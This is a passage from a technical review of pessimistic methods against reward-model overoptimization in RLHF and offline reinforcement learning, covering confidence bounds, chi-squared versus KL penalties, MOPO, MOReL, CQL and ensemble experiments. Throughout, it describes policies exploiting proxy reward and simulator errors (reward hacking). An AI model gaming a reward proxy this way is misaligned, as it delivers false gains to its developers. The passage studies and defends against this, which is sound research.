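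A policy learned with pessimism can differ from the policy that produced the data. Jin and colleagues point out that it can do much better than that policy if the data include enough good choices among many mediocre ones.

Picking the option with the highest average reward in the data has no comparable guarantee. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that, for any dataset size of at least 500 trials, there is a bandit in which the best option supplies more than 90% of the data on average, but picking the option with the highest average still loses almost 0.3 in expectation.

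### The case against treating pessimism as uniquely optimal

Pessimism does better in the bandit example because the rarely tried options are poor. If one of those hundred options instead had a true mean of 1 and the other 99 had a true mean of 0, choosing the highest average would always find the best option. Choosing pessimistically would still give the option worth about 0.6, a loss of about 0.4.

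Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, turn this kind of reversal into a general objection. They study rules that add a multiple of the confidence margin to each option's average and pick the highest total. A negative multiple is pessimistic, zero is greedy, and a positive multiple is optimistic. When the number of trials of each option is fixed, a wide range of these rules are minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor, meaning that their worst-case losses are about as small as possible. The worst case for each rule can always involve the options with the least data. Minimax optimality therefore doesn't give a reason to prefer pessimism, and the paper concludes that choosing among these rules requires a finer criterion.

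Rashidinejad and colleagues take the worst case only over problems in which the best option supplies at least 1/C of the data. Pessimism is optimal for these problems, up to a logarithmic factor, when C is at least 2. In the reversed example, the best option supplied one of the 1,100 trials, so C is about 1,100 and the theorem gives no useful guarantee. Pessimism is defensible there only as a way to avoid doing much worse than the well-tested option.

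Even under this criterion, pessimism is not always best. If there is only one prompt and the best option makes up more than half the data, picking the most-tried option is better because its expected loss falls exponentially with N instead of as 1/√N. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single setting of the margin is optimal both above and below this one-half threshold. But RLHF always has many prompts, and with two or more, the pessimistic rule is optimal up to logarithmic factors for every value of C.

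So the reply succeeds if the aim is to do at least as well as some policy that the data cover. This aim is reasonable for a language model because the reference policy is already usable and most text it almost never produces is bad. A developer looking for rare, brilliant responses would have less reason to accept this aim, and would need new labels anyway to confirm that the responses were brilliant.

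### From counting trials to comparing responses

Counts don't give useful error margins for language, because nearly every response in a dataset appears only once. An error margin must therefore generalize from labelled responses to similar ones. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) does this for a linear reward, v(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y), where φ is a known feature vector, such as the output of a language model with its last layer removed, and θ is an unknown weight vector.

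They first fit θ̂ to the comparisons with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. Then they compute the matrix Σ, the average over all compared pairs of d dᵀ, where d is the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. This matrix records how much the comparisons vary in each direction of feature space. The pessimistic value of a policy with average features m is

θ̂ · (m − b) − f · √( (m − b)ᵀ (Σ + cI)⁻¹ (m − b) ).

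The vector b is a baseline, c is a small constant that makes the matrix invertible, and f is the width of a confidence region for θ. This width shrinks roughly as 1/√n for n comparisons. The formula gives the policy's lowest value over all θ in that region.

Suppose there are 10,000 comparisons. In 9,900 of them, the two responses differ by one unit in the first feature only, and in the other 100 they differ by one unit in the second only. The penalty for moving one unit from the baseline along the second feature is then about ten times as large as the penalty for moving one unit along the first. Collecting 300 more comparisons that vary the second feature would halve the penalty on it. The matrix can also be used to choose which labels to collect next. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing responses whose feature difference the data cover worst.

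The baseline removes the arbitrary constant that causes trouble in ensembles. If a feature has the same value for every response, comparisons can't be used to estimate its weight. Without a baseline, the penalty could then become arbitrarily large, even though that weight doesn't affect which response is chosen. Subtracting a typical feature vector removes the feature's contribution to the penalty. Zhu and colleagues recommend the most common feature vector in the data.

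They prove that the pessimistic policy's shortfall is at most a constant times the penalty term for the best policy. They also construct a case with four options in which simply maximizing the fitted reward, without pessimism, gives an expected shortfall of at least 0.1 no matter how large the number of comparisons, n, while the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks as 1/√n.

Because of its square root, the theorem's penalty for a single response has the same form as a constant times the standard deviation from a Bayesian last layer. UWO instead subtracts a multiple of the variance. Coste and colleagues found that a coefficient of 0.5 worked best for best-of-n sampling. With that coefficient, when the ensemble members' scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, UWO subtracts only 0.125, while a margin of two standard deviations would subtract 1.0. The UWO penalty doesn't reach two standard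 deviations until the standard deviation is 4. UWO may still rank responses well, but a score below the mean is not enough for the theorem to apply.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not be directly usable when the whole reward model is a neural network. As a practical substitute, they mention penalties that keep a policy close to its starting point, which they say their analysis helps justify. Later work has questioned whether this rationale holds for the KL penalty.

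### When distance from the reference policy is enough

A penalty on a policy's overall distance can limit reward errors if the distance is of the right kind. Let w be the ratio π(y | x)/π₀(y | x), and let ε be the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the reference policy's responses. The average error under π equals the average of w · |r − v| under π₀. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

E_π[|r − v|] ≤ ε · √C_π, where C_π = E_π[w].

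C_π is milder than Rashidinejad and colleagues' coverage coefficient because it uses the average ratio instead of the largest. It equals the chi-squared divergence plus one, so it is still 20 for the policy that always uses the phrase. A chi-squared penalty therefore limits how much reward error a policy can exploit, even if we know only the average error on the reference policy.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses this inequality to argue that the KL penalty is too weak, because it lets a response's probability grow exponentially with its score. The optimal policy under a KL penalty has w proportional to exp(r/β). If the penalty is instead β times half the chi-squared divergence, w is max(0, (r − τ)/β), where the threshold τ makes the probabilities sum to one. A response's probability then grows only linearly with its score above τ.

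Their example has a familiar option that the reference policy gives half the time, with a true reward of 0.5. Two rare options have a probability of 1 in 2,000 each, and one is worth 1 and the other 0. Everything else is worth 0. With 1,000 comparisons, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare option appears in the data, and the reward model may then mistake the bad one for the good one. The policies that maximize the two objectives behave very differently in that event:

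| β | KL: familiar option | KL: overrated option | Chi-squared: familiar option | Chi-squared: overrated option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 88% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| 0.10 | 87% | 13% | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.05 | 4% | 96% | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 100% | 97.4% | 2.6% |

The KL penalty can still do fairly well here. At β ≈ 0.145, the policy puts 94% of its probability on the familiar option, but with a β one third that size, the penalty fails badly. Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate construction in which no value of β works. The chi-squared penalty works over a wide range of β values.

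They turn the idea into a training method, χPO, by changing one line of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly on comparisons. DPO uses the logarithm of w as an implicit reward, and χPO uses w plus its logarithm. With a suitable β, χPO's shortfall against any comparison policy scales as √(C_π/n). They know of no way to find the ideal β from data, because it depends on unknown quantities.

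The same inequality helps explain best-of-n sampling. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) bounds the method's shortfall by two terms. One is proportional to C_π/n, up to a logarithmic factor, and shrinks as more samples make a good response more likely. The other is ε√n and grows as the search finds more of the reward model's errors. With ε = 0.01, the second term is 0.1 at 100 samples and 1 at 10,000, which is the whole range if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Even with the ideal n, the shortfall can scale as ε^(2/3), while the best achievable rate is ε. When ε is 0.001, these differ by a factor of ten, ignoring constants.

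Their alternative draws n samples to estimate the threshold τ, then accepts new samples with a probability proportional to max(0, (r − τ)/β). Suppose 999 responses score 0 and one scores 5. Best-of-n always returns the outlier, while this chi-squared rule with β = 1 returns it about 0.6% of the time. The rule's guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows. On a benchmark of grade-school math problems, its accuracy stayed roughly steady or rose with more samples where best-of-n eventually got worse.

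The two divergences differ most when reward errors are heavy-tailed, a case in which Kwa and colleagues showed that a KL penalty can fail. Suppose the probability that a reference response's score is too high by more than t is 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. A policy that gives such responses 0.5% of the time gains at least 5 points of false reward on average. Its KL divergence is only about 0.07 nats, but its chi-squared divergence is about 25,000. The chi-squared bound still holds because the mean squared error is finite, but it would fail too if the tails were heavy enough to make that error infinite. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem in both of their papers by assuming that rewards lie in a fixed range.

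Even so, the chi-squared penalty does not replace a margin on each response. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider the penalty overly conservative because it treats all unusual responses alike, whether or not their scores are likely to be wrong. They instead subtract a novelty penalty from each score, and prove that this improves on best-of-n for linear rewards under strong conditions.

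The optimality result in the 2025 paper doesn't contradict them, because it covers only methods whose sole information is scores and reference probabilities. Huang and colleagues show that any such method can fall short by at least ¼ · ε√C, which is about 0.11 when C is 20 and ε is 0.1. A valid margin adds information. If labels establish that scores for responses with the familiar phrase are off by at most 0.01, the shortfall against always using the phrase is at most 0.02. So in theory, a penalty for each response can beat any penalty on distance if the margin is valid.

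### What has to be true for the margin to be valid

Hoeffding's inequality gives a valid margin because each trial is an independent draw of the reward. For an option with no trials, Rashidinejad and colleagues set the margin to the full range of possible rewards, which is always safe. The members of an ensemble are not independent draws of the reward, and they may agree even on a response unlike any in the data, so their spread may be too small to be a safe margin.

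When the margin is sometimes too small, the bound needs an extra term equal to the amount by which r − G exceeds v, averaged over the learned policy's responses. This resembles the term that pessimism was supposed to remove. Training now favors responses whose penalized score is too high, so r − G becomes a new proxy with its own errors. Suppose every member of an ensemble overrates a response by about 3 points and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.1. Subtracting two standard deviations still leaves about 2.8 points of false reward for the policy to exploit.

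The theorems for comparisons also assume that the model class contains the true reward. Zhu and colleagues assume that some weighting of the known features gives it exactly. If the features capture only length, which correlates with quality in the data but doesn't cause it, pessimism offers less protection as comparisons accumulate, because the margin on the length weight shrinks towards zero while the error remains.

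If preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula, for example because people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no single score can represent them, whatever features it uses. The goal then becomes a policy that no other policy beats on average. Huang and colleagues prove that data that cover one good policy are no longer enough for a guarantee in this case.

Even when every assumption holds, the constants in these theorems are very large. If one response is far better than another, labellers almost always choose it, so their choices reveal little about the size of the difference. The bound for χPO therefore includes a factor of e^(2R) for rewards with a range of R. For a range of 5 points this factor is about 22,000. Even ignoring the other factors, it would take roughly half a billion comparisons to bring the bound below 5 points, the full range of the reward. The theorems show how the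 shortfall depends on coverage and data, but a developer can't use them to decide how large a penalty to use.

Biased labels cause a failure that more data cannot fix. Jin and colleagues let the data collector choose actions in any way, even adversarially, but the recorded rewards must come from the problem that the policy will face. If labellers add a bias h(x, y) to the true reward, for instance by favouring confident answers, the reward model learns v + h and G bounds the error relative to that sum. Applying the theorem to v + h and subtracting the bias gives

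V(π̂) ≥ V(π) − 2 E_π[G] − (E_π̂[h] − E_π[h]).

The last term is the learned policy's extra bias compared with π, and G has no effect on it. In the bandit example, suppose the well-tested option's recorded average of 0.6 is 0.35 too high. Its true mean is then 0.25, worse than the alternatives, but its lower bound of 0.54 is still the highest. Another 99,000 trials with the same bias would raise that bound to 0.59.

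A KL penalty partly limits this term, because the penalty applies whether or not the labels are right. By Pinsker's inequality, the average bias can differ from its level under the reference policy by at most the range of h times √(KL/2). This bound is a tenth of the range at 0.02 nats and the whole range at 2 nats, so it sets no useful limit at the 6 to 10 nats that best-of-n sampling reached in the experiments of Gao and colleagues.

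## Evidence from offline reinforcement learning in simulated control tasks

Researchers tried uncertainty penalties on simulated robots about three years before Coste and colleagues tried them on reward models. In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns a policy from a fixed log of past behaviour, without new trials. The log usually comes from a physics simulator in which a robot, such as a one-legged hopper, earns reward for moving forward. Each entry records a state (the positions and speeds of the robot's joints), an action (the forces its motors applied), the reward and the next state. After training, researchers run the policy in the simulator to measure its true return, the total reward it collects.

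Offline reinforcement learning has much the same difficulty as training against a reward model. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) explains how it arises. Algorithms usually fit a value function Q(s, a), which predicts the total future reward after action a in state s. The logged data cover only some actions, and Q may be far too high for others. A policy that maximizes Q moves towards these overestimated actions. An online learner would try them and correct the values, but an offline learner can't try them.

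One remedy is to keep the learned policy close to the policy that produced the logged data. Behavior-regularized actor-critic (BRAC) penalizes a divergence between the two, such as the KL divergence, which makes it similar to the KL penalty in RLHF. BEAR restricts the learned policy to actions that the policy that produced the data might plausibly have taken.

### Subtracting uncertainty in a learned simulator

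Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO* (model-based offline policy optimization), wanted policies that could leave the logged behaviour where doing so was safe. Their method has four steps:

1. Train an ensemble of neural networks on the log. Each takes a state and an action and outputs a normal distribution over the next state and reward.
2. Start from a logged state and let the current policy act for a few steps inside this learned simulator.
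3. Replace each simulated reward r with r − λu, where u is the estimated uncertainty about that step.
4. Update the policy on a mixture of logged and simulated steps, then return to step 2.

The error in the learned simulator's estimate of a policy's return comes only from the difference in value between its predicted next states and the real ones. If the penalty λu is at least as large as that difference at every step, a version of the lower-confidence-bound guarantee holds.

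Nobody can compute a u that is certain to be large enough, so MOPO estimates u with the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts. Each network predicts its own standard deviation, which is meant to describe randomness in the environment, so this measure differs from disagreement between networks. The benchmark robots follow deterministic physics, so the predicted standard deviation mostly reflects how poorly the network fitted similar steps. Yu, Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no guarantee, and they choose λ by experiment.

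### Halting where the ensemble disagrees

*MOReL* (Kidambi et al., 2020), published at about the same time, uses a threshold instead of a graduated penalty. It trains four networks to predict the next state, each with different initial weights and a different order of training data. For each state and action, it finds the largest distance between any two of their predictions. If that distance exceeds the threshold, the learned simulator moves the robot to an extra state called HALT, where it stays and receives a reward of −κ at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.99, those penalties add up to about 100κ.

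A policy trained this way can visit any state where the networks' predictions agree, including states that never occurred in the log. MOPO's gradual penalty also allows the policy to take a few risky steps if it then returns to familiar states, but HALT rules this out.

Kidambi and colleagues also trained policies in the learned simulator with no safeguard. These policies often did as well as the best methods that used no simulator, but on three of the four robots their true return could fall quickly after a few hundred updates. The researchers attribute the fall to the policy exploiting the simulator's errors, as happens in overoptimization. With halting, the true return rose almost steadily, and the return in the pessimistic simulator never exceeded it by much.

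### Lowering the values of unseen actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the method of Kumar and colleagues, has no learned simulator and no uncertainty estimate. It adds one term to the loss for the value function:

α · ( average Q over actions drawn from μ − average Q over logged actions ).

The distribution μ gives more probability to actions that currently have high values. Training therefore lowers the values of these actions and raises those of actions in the logged data, while the rest of the loss keeps Q consistent with the recorded rewards. PET, the pessimistic reward model of Xu and colleagues, works in a similar way.

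If every action has its own entry in a table, setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows what the extra term does. It lowers the value of action a by

α · [ μ(a | s) / π_log(a | s) − 1 ],

where π_log is the logged policy. When μ is the policy being trained, the average of this penalty over the policy's own actions is α times the chi-squared divergence, a link that *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also draws. As with language models, that divergence depends only on the two policies' probabilities and not on how many times an action appears in the log.

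More data allows a smaller α, but the same α applies to every state, and the theorem requires it to be large enough for the least-visited ones. Tabular CQL therefore penalizes distance from the policy that collected the data. With a neural network, lowering one action's value also changes the values of similar actions, so the actual penalty depends on how the network generalizes.

### Benchmark scores

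The D4RL benchmark scores policies on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert. Each of its three main robots has four datasets. "Random" comes from an untrained policy and "medium" from a partly trained one. "Replay" contains everything recorded while a policy was learning, and "medium-expert" combines data from partly and fully trained policies. Kidambi and colleagues collected scores for several methods, which average as follows over the three robots:

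| Method | What limits the policy | Random | Medium | Replay | Medium-expert | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOReL | Halting on disagreement | 38.8 | 71.8 | 61.2 | 85.9 | 64.4 |
| MOPO | Penalty on predicted spread | 19.9 | 29.4 | 53.2 | 43.9 | 36.6 |
| CQL | Lower values for unlogged actions | 17.7 | 68.5 | 42.5 | 90.7 | 54.9 |
| BEAR | Restriction to plausible logged actions | 14.6 | 51.0 | 30.5 | 63.3 | 39.8 |
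| BRAC | Penalty on divergence | 15.1 | 52.8 | 16.4 | 41.4 | 31.4 |

MOReL did much better than the methods that keep the policy near the logged data, but MOPO did not. MOPO's advantage over BRAC comes almost entirely from the replay data, which mix the behaviour of many policies. BRAC scored far higher than MOPO on the medium data, which come from one mediocre policy. Preference data for RLHF often come from a single, fairly capable model, so they probably resemble the medium data most.

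The same learning algorithm without MOPO's penalty averaged 23.5, so the penalty raised the average by about 13 points. But on the hopper's medium-expert data, the penalty lowered the score from 56.0 to 23.7.

Uncertainty penalties had a clearer advantage when the task changed. Yu, Thomas and colleagues took a log of a simulated two-legged "cheetah" learning to run and relabelled the rewards to favour jumping. The best logged episode earned 1,809 under the new reward. MOPO earned 4,017, the unpenalized algorithm 2,971, and the best version of BRAC 1,070. BRAC keeps its policy near the logged running behaviour, so it can't learn to jump well, however good its value estimates are.

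The benchmark averages are weaker evidence than they look, because the methods also differ in their data and tuning. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) note in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that MOReL's scores came from a newer release of the benchmark with better data. Better engineering also improved distance penalties. In *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) added several seemingly minor design choices to TD3+BC, a simple method that rewards imitation of the logged actions. Across 51 datasets, the modified method outperformed the other available methods that did not use an ensemble.

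### Do the estimates follow the true error?

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) argue in *COMBO* that uncertainty estimates from neural networks are too unreliable to build a method on. On two tasks that require new behaviour, the jumping cheetah and a four-legged "ant" that must run at an angle, they fitted a line relating MOPO's uncertainty estimate to the simulator's true error. The estimate predicted the error poorly on both tasks.

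The alternative, COMBO, keeps the learned simulator but replaces the uncertainty penalty with a version of CQL's extra term, which lowers the values of simulated states and actions and raises those of logged ones. On the jumping task, COMBO earned 5,309, against 4,017 for MOPO, 3,229 for MOReL and 741 for CQL. In another task, a robot arm had to close a door using logs from a task that rewarded opening it. COMBO succeeded 98% of the time and MOPO 66%. COMBO averaged 66.8 across the twelve D4RL datasets.

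These results show that a method can do very well without an explicit uncertainty estimate. Yu, Kumar and colleagues suggest that poor estimates may have limited MOPO and MOReL, but they examined the predicted spread and not the disagreement that MOReL uses, and the results don't establish that explanation. CQL also avoids uncertainty estimates but came last on the jumping task, so much of COMBO's success there must come from combining CQL's term with a simulator.

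Lu and colleagues tested the estimates more thoroughly. First, they trained simulators on one dataset and measured their errors on data from other policies. They then ran a harder test, aimed at the errors that matter most for pessimism. They trained policies in the simulator with no penalty, selected the five whose simulated returns most exceeded their true returns, and replayed those policies' simulated steps in the real physics engine. The table gives the rank correlation between each estimate and the true error, where 1 means that the estimate orders the errors perfectly:

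| Estimate | Cheetah, other policies' data | Hopper, other policies' data | Cheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted spread (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Largest disagreement (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
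| KL between one member and the rest | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The ensemble standard deviation, which combines the members' disagreement with their predicted spreads, did best or tied for best on each test. Estimates that depend on the exact shape of the predicted distributions were close to useless on the cheetah task. On that task, even the best estimate's correlation with the model's errors fell from 0.82 to 0.61 once a policy had exploited those errors. In RLHF, an uncertainty estimate that looks good on held-out data may likewise do worse on the responses the policy learns to produce.

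Lu and colleagues also checked whether the estimates only measure distance from the data. They labelled the 10% of simulated steps with the largest errors and, separately, the 10% farthest from any logged point. The ensemble standard deviation was higher for a large-error step than for an ordinary one 90% of the time, but higher for a distant step than for a nearer one only 79% of the time. Some distant steps had accurate predictions and low estimated uncertainty. This is the best evidence from control tasks that an uncertainty penalty can track where a model is accurate, not just how close it is to its data.

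For the largest 1% of errors, the same ranking figure was 93%, but the average precision was only about 0.25. Average precision is roughly the share of flagged steps that actually have errors this large, averaged over possible thresholds. Random flagging would give 0.01, so the estimate is informative, but most steps it flags as extreme are false alarms.

Tuning mattered more than the choice between most of these methods. In the researchers' own runs, MOPO averaged 34.2. The average rose to 49.0 with the ensemble standard deviation, longer simulated runs and one automatic rule for λ, and to 65.2 with a search over settings for each dataset, about level with MOReL and COMBO. The best values of λ ranged from 0.21 to 39.08, and the best number of simulated steps from 5 to 47. Such a search requires measuring how well each candidate policy really performs, which someone with only logged data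 can't do. COMBO's settings came from the logged data alone, which is a practical advantage.

### Why ensemble members need separate training targets

Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) identified a further problem with ensembles of value functions in *Why So Pessimistic?*. Training every member on the same target can turn the intended penalty into a bonus. A value function's target for one step is the reward plus the discounted value of the next step, which is itself an estimate the function has learned. Many algorithms compute one cautious target for the whole ensemble, such as the members' mean minus their standard deviation, and train every member on it.

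For example, suppose that members disagree about action A with a standard deviation of 1 and about action B with a standard deviation of 2. Suppose the network generalizes so that lowering B's value by 1 raises A's by 0.75. With a shared cautious target, all members lower B by 2, which raises A by 1.5. Subtracting A's own standard deviation of 1 leaves a bonus of 0.5. With separate targets, each member passes its own error about B on to A. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation for A becomes √(1² + 1.5²), or about 1.8, and the method subtracts that full amount.

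Ghasemipour and colleagues proved that separate targets can't produce such a bonus in very wide networks. Shared targets produced one in 221 of the 1,000 small problems they generated at random. They then trained separate value networks, each on its own targets, and maximized the mean of the networks' estimates minus a multiple of the standard deviation. This clearly beat well-tuned alternatives on difficult maze tasks. Ensembles that approximate separate networks with less compute did about as well on easy tasks but failed on the mazes.

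Standard RLHF scores a whole response once, so its reward models learn from labels and not from each other's estimates, and the shared-target problem doesn't arise in their training. The result for ensembles that share parts to save compute is more relevant, since reward models with shared parts are common, though even separately trained reward models share errors.

### Where the practice stands in 2026

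Both original designs are still in use. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) describes MOPO's penalty as simple and effective, but says it often fails to reach expert-level performance even when the log contains examples of it. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cuts off simulated runs that enter a flagged region, and shows that this is equivalent to planning with a HALT state that has no large negative reward.

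In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty for Efficient Offline World Model Training*, Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026) train the simulator itself with rollouts that stop when its five output heads disagree too much. For a simulated four-legged robot, this took 72% less rollout computation than always predicting 32 steps ahead and gave smaller errors. Always predicting 8 steps ahead saved almost as much computation, but its errors grew faster over long runs. They also report that an uncertainty penalty closed the gap between a policy's return in the learned simulator and in the physics simulator.

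Much current work tries to make pessimism less crude. In *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026) describe planning for the worst model in an ensemble as too conservative. They keep the several models that predict the lowest values and average them with weights proportional to exp(−q/λ), where q is a model's predicted value. This weighting produces the same shift towards low scores that Hahami and colleagues derive for reward ensembles.

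Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Penalization* that uniform penalties also suppress unfamiliar actions that would have helped. Their method treats an action as unfamiliar if a diffusion model trained on the logged data reconstructs it badly. It then predicts the state that the action would lead to. The action gets a bonus if that state is familiar and its estimated value is at least as high as that of the state after the best familiar action. Otherwise, training pushes the action's value towards the lowest possible. The method matched or outperformed earlier ones across the benchmarks, but the bonus relies on learned predictions and values, so an error in either could reward a bad action.

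### What carries over to language models

When a language model adds a token, the next state is the old text plus that token, so there is no transition to learn and no learned simulator for the policy to exploit. In MOPO's analysis, the entire penalty comes from errors in predicted transitions, so with a known reward it would be zero for text. Yu, Thomas and colleagues extend their theory to unknown rewards by treating the reward as part of the next state, and RLHF needs only this extension. Most of the evidence on uncertainty estimates therefore concerns errors in predicted transitions, which don't occur in text generation.

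Uncertainty was probably easier to estimate in the simulated robot tasks than it is for language model rewards. Every logged transition includes the exact next state, which consists of 105 numbers in one version of the ant task. A preference label provides at most one bit, may be wrong, and doesn't include the reward itself. Robots also move fairly smoothly, so nearby states usually behave alike, while a single word can reverse the meaning of a response. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different responses of just 100 tokens. Rank correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 are therefore likely to be near the upper end of what a reward ensemble could achieve.

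Text generation also has advantages over control tasks. Errors in a learned simulator can build up over many steps, but a response normally receives only one score, so a reward error enters once. The reference policy is also far better than the random behaviour in some robot logs, so staying close to it sacrifices less performance, which makes conditions more favourable to the KL penalty than in the control benchmarks.

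Researchers could apply the harder test that Lu and colleagues ran to language models almost unchanged. They would train a policy against the proxy reward without a penalty, find the responses whose proxy scores most exceed their gold scores, and check whether the uncertainty estimate is high for those responses.

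## Ensemble penalties against KL penalties in experiments with a simulated judge

Coste and colleagues were the first to study whether ensembles of reward models limit overoptimization in language models. They used the setup of Gao and colleagues, in which a large "gold" reward model replaces human judges. This let them measure the true reward of any response and compare ensemble penalties directly with an ordinary KL penalty.

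### The setup of the first study

The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter language model from the open Pythia family. It wrote two responses to each of 46,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model trained on human preferences chose the better one. Human labellers often disagree on about a quarter of comparisons, so the researchers also made a noisy version of the dataset by reversing 25% of the choices. On each version they trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The main experiments used reward models with 44 million parameters, about 1/160 the size of the gold model. The reward models predicted between 60% and 75% of held-out choices correctly.

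The researchers optimized against these models using best-of-n sampling and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in small increments. They sampled up to 12,500 responses per prompt for best-of-n, which corresponds to 8.4 nats of KL divergence, and ran PPO for 3,000 steps. For both methods, they compared a single reward model with the mean of the five scores, worst-case optimization (WCO) and uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO).

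The KL values for PPO and best-of-n sampling aren't comparable. For PPO, the researchers estimated the divergence as half the average squared log-ratio between the policy's and the reference policy's probabilities. This estimate is accurate only while the two policies are similar. If the log-ratio were 10 for every response, the true divergence would be 10 nats and the estimate would be 50. The PPO curves run to an estimated 150, but this doesn't mean PPO moved the policy 18 times as far as best-of-n sampling did.

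### Best-of-n sampling

With clean labels, all three ensemble rules raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single reward model. With noisy labels, the gain was up to about 75%. WCO and UWO showed no overoptimization in either case, but plain averaging did when the labels were noisy. If one member badly overrates a response, its score still raises the average.

The 30% gain with clean labels probably has little to do with preventing reward hacking. Coste and colleagues found overoptimization hard to observe in best-of-n sampling without label noise, at least with the number of samples their compute allowed. Scoring 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours of GPU time. An ensemble can raise the gold score in that situation because five models rank responses more accurately than one.

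Percentage gains in a reward score also depend on where its zero lies, and Bradley-Terry training leaves the zero arbitrary. A rise from 0.8 to 1.4 is a 75% gain, but if we add 2 to every score, the same rise is from 2.8 to 3.4, a 21% gain. Win rates don't have this problem, because they depend only on which of two responses to the same prompt has the higher gold score.

### PPO with and without a KL penalty

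Without a KL penalty, WCO and UWO reduced overoptimization in PPO and ended with higher gold scores than the alternatives, but their gold scores still fell eventually. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented the fall without notably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 for the same stability, which lowered its gold score considerably. The penalty for moving 10 nats from the reference policy is 2 points of reward at a weight of 0.2 but only 0.1 points at 0.01, so the ensembles let the policy move much further towards responses that were actually better.

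A KL penalty strong enough on its own to keep the policy away from overrated responses also kept it away from good ones. The ensemble penalty separated the two well enough to allow a KL weight 20 times smaller. This is good evidence that disagreement within the ensemble contains information that a KL penalty lacks.

In the runs without a KL penalty, if the lowest of the five scores keeps rising under WCO while the gold score falls, the policy must be finding responses that all five reward models overrate. Shared errors are unsurprising, because the reward models started from the same pretrained checkpoint and were trained on the same data. In this experiment, a small KL penalty was enough to keep the policy away from these errors.

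Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance between the reward models' scores during PPO. With clean labels, it almost tripled when the policy was trained on the mean score, but rose relatively little under UWO. With noisy labels, it started much higher and grew about 2.5-fold under the mean, compared with about 20% under UWO with a λ of 0.1. Optimizing the mean therefore moved the policy towards responses on which the models' scores differed more, as the theory of pessimism predicts.

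WCO and UWO matched or beat the average single reward model at every KL weight the researchers tried, and their lead was largest at small weights. Hahami and colleagues expect the choice of rule to matter little under heavy KL regularization, where all the rules approach the mean. A simpler explanation is that a strong KL penalty keeps the policy among responses that resemble the training data, where the ensemble members mostly agree and an uncertainty penalty has little effect.

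The results were similar with 35% label noise and for most reasonable values of λ. Ensembles of four members did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but adding a fifth member helped little. When the researchers extended training to 10,000 steps with a KL weight of 0.01, the ensembles' gold scores stayed close to their best.

The main PPO results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers picked the KL weight that gave each method the best final gold score. With noisy labels, this was 0.1 for the mean and 0.01 for the others. A developer has no gold score and might choose a worse weight. Validation loss would not help much in selecting a safe reward model either, since the single model with the highest loss did not overoptimize in best-of-n sampling, while others with lower losses did. This is a practical reason to use several models.

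### How much of the gain comes from pessimism

An ensemble combines two benefits. Averaging cancels some of the members' individual errors, and the penalty on disagreement adds caution. To separate them, we can compare the mean with UWO. The table gives the share of prompts on which each method's response had a higher gold score than the response obtained with a single reward model, all with 25% label noise:

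| Optimization method | Reward model size | Mean | UWO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n | 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| PPO | 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| PPO | 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n sampling with the larger reward models, UWO exceeds an even split by 23.8 points, and averaging alone exceeds it by 22.3. The results are also close for the 44-million-parameter models, with 57.8% for the mean and 58.2% for UWO. Even where averaging overoptimized, it did only slightly worse than UWO on this measure.

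In PPO, the penalty adds roughly 7 to 8 points to the win rate. With the smallest reward models, averaging without the penalty barely beats a single model. The win rates vary by about 3.5 points depending on which of the five single models is the opponent, so these differences are meaningful but imprecise. PPO changes the policy and can move it to responses that the reference policy would almost never produce. A penalty has less to prevent in best-of-n sampling, which can only choose among the reference policy's responses.

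### Adapters and shared heads

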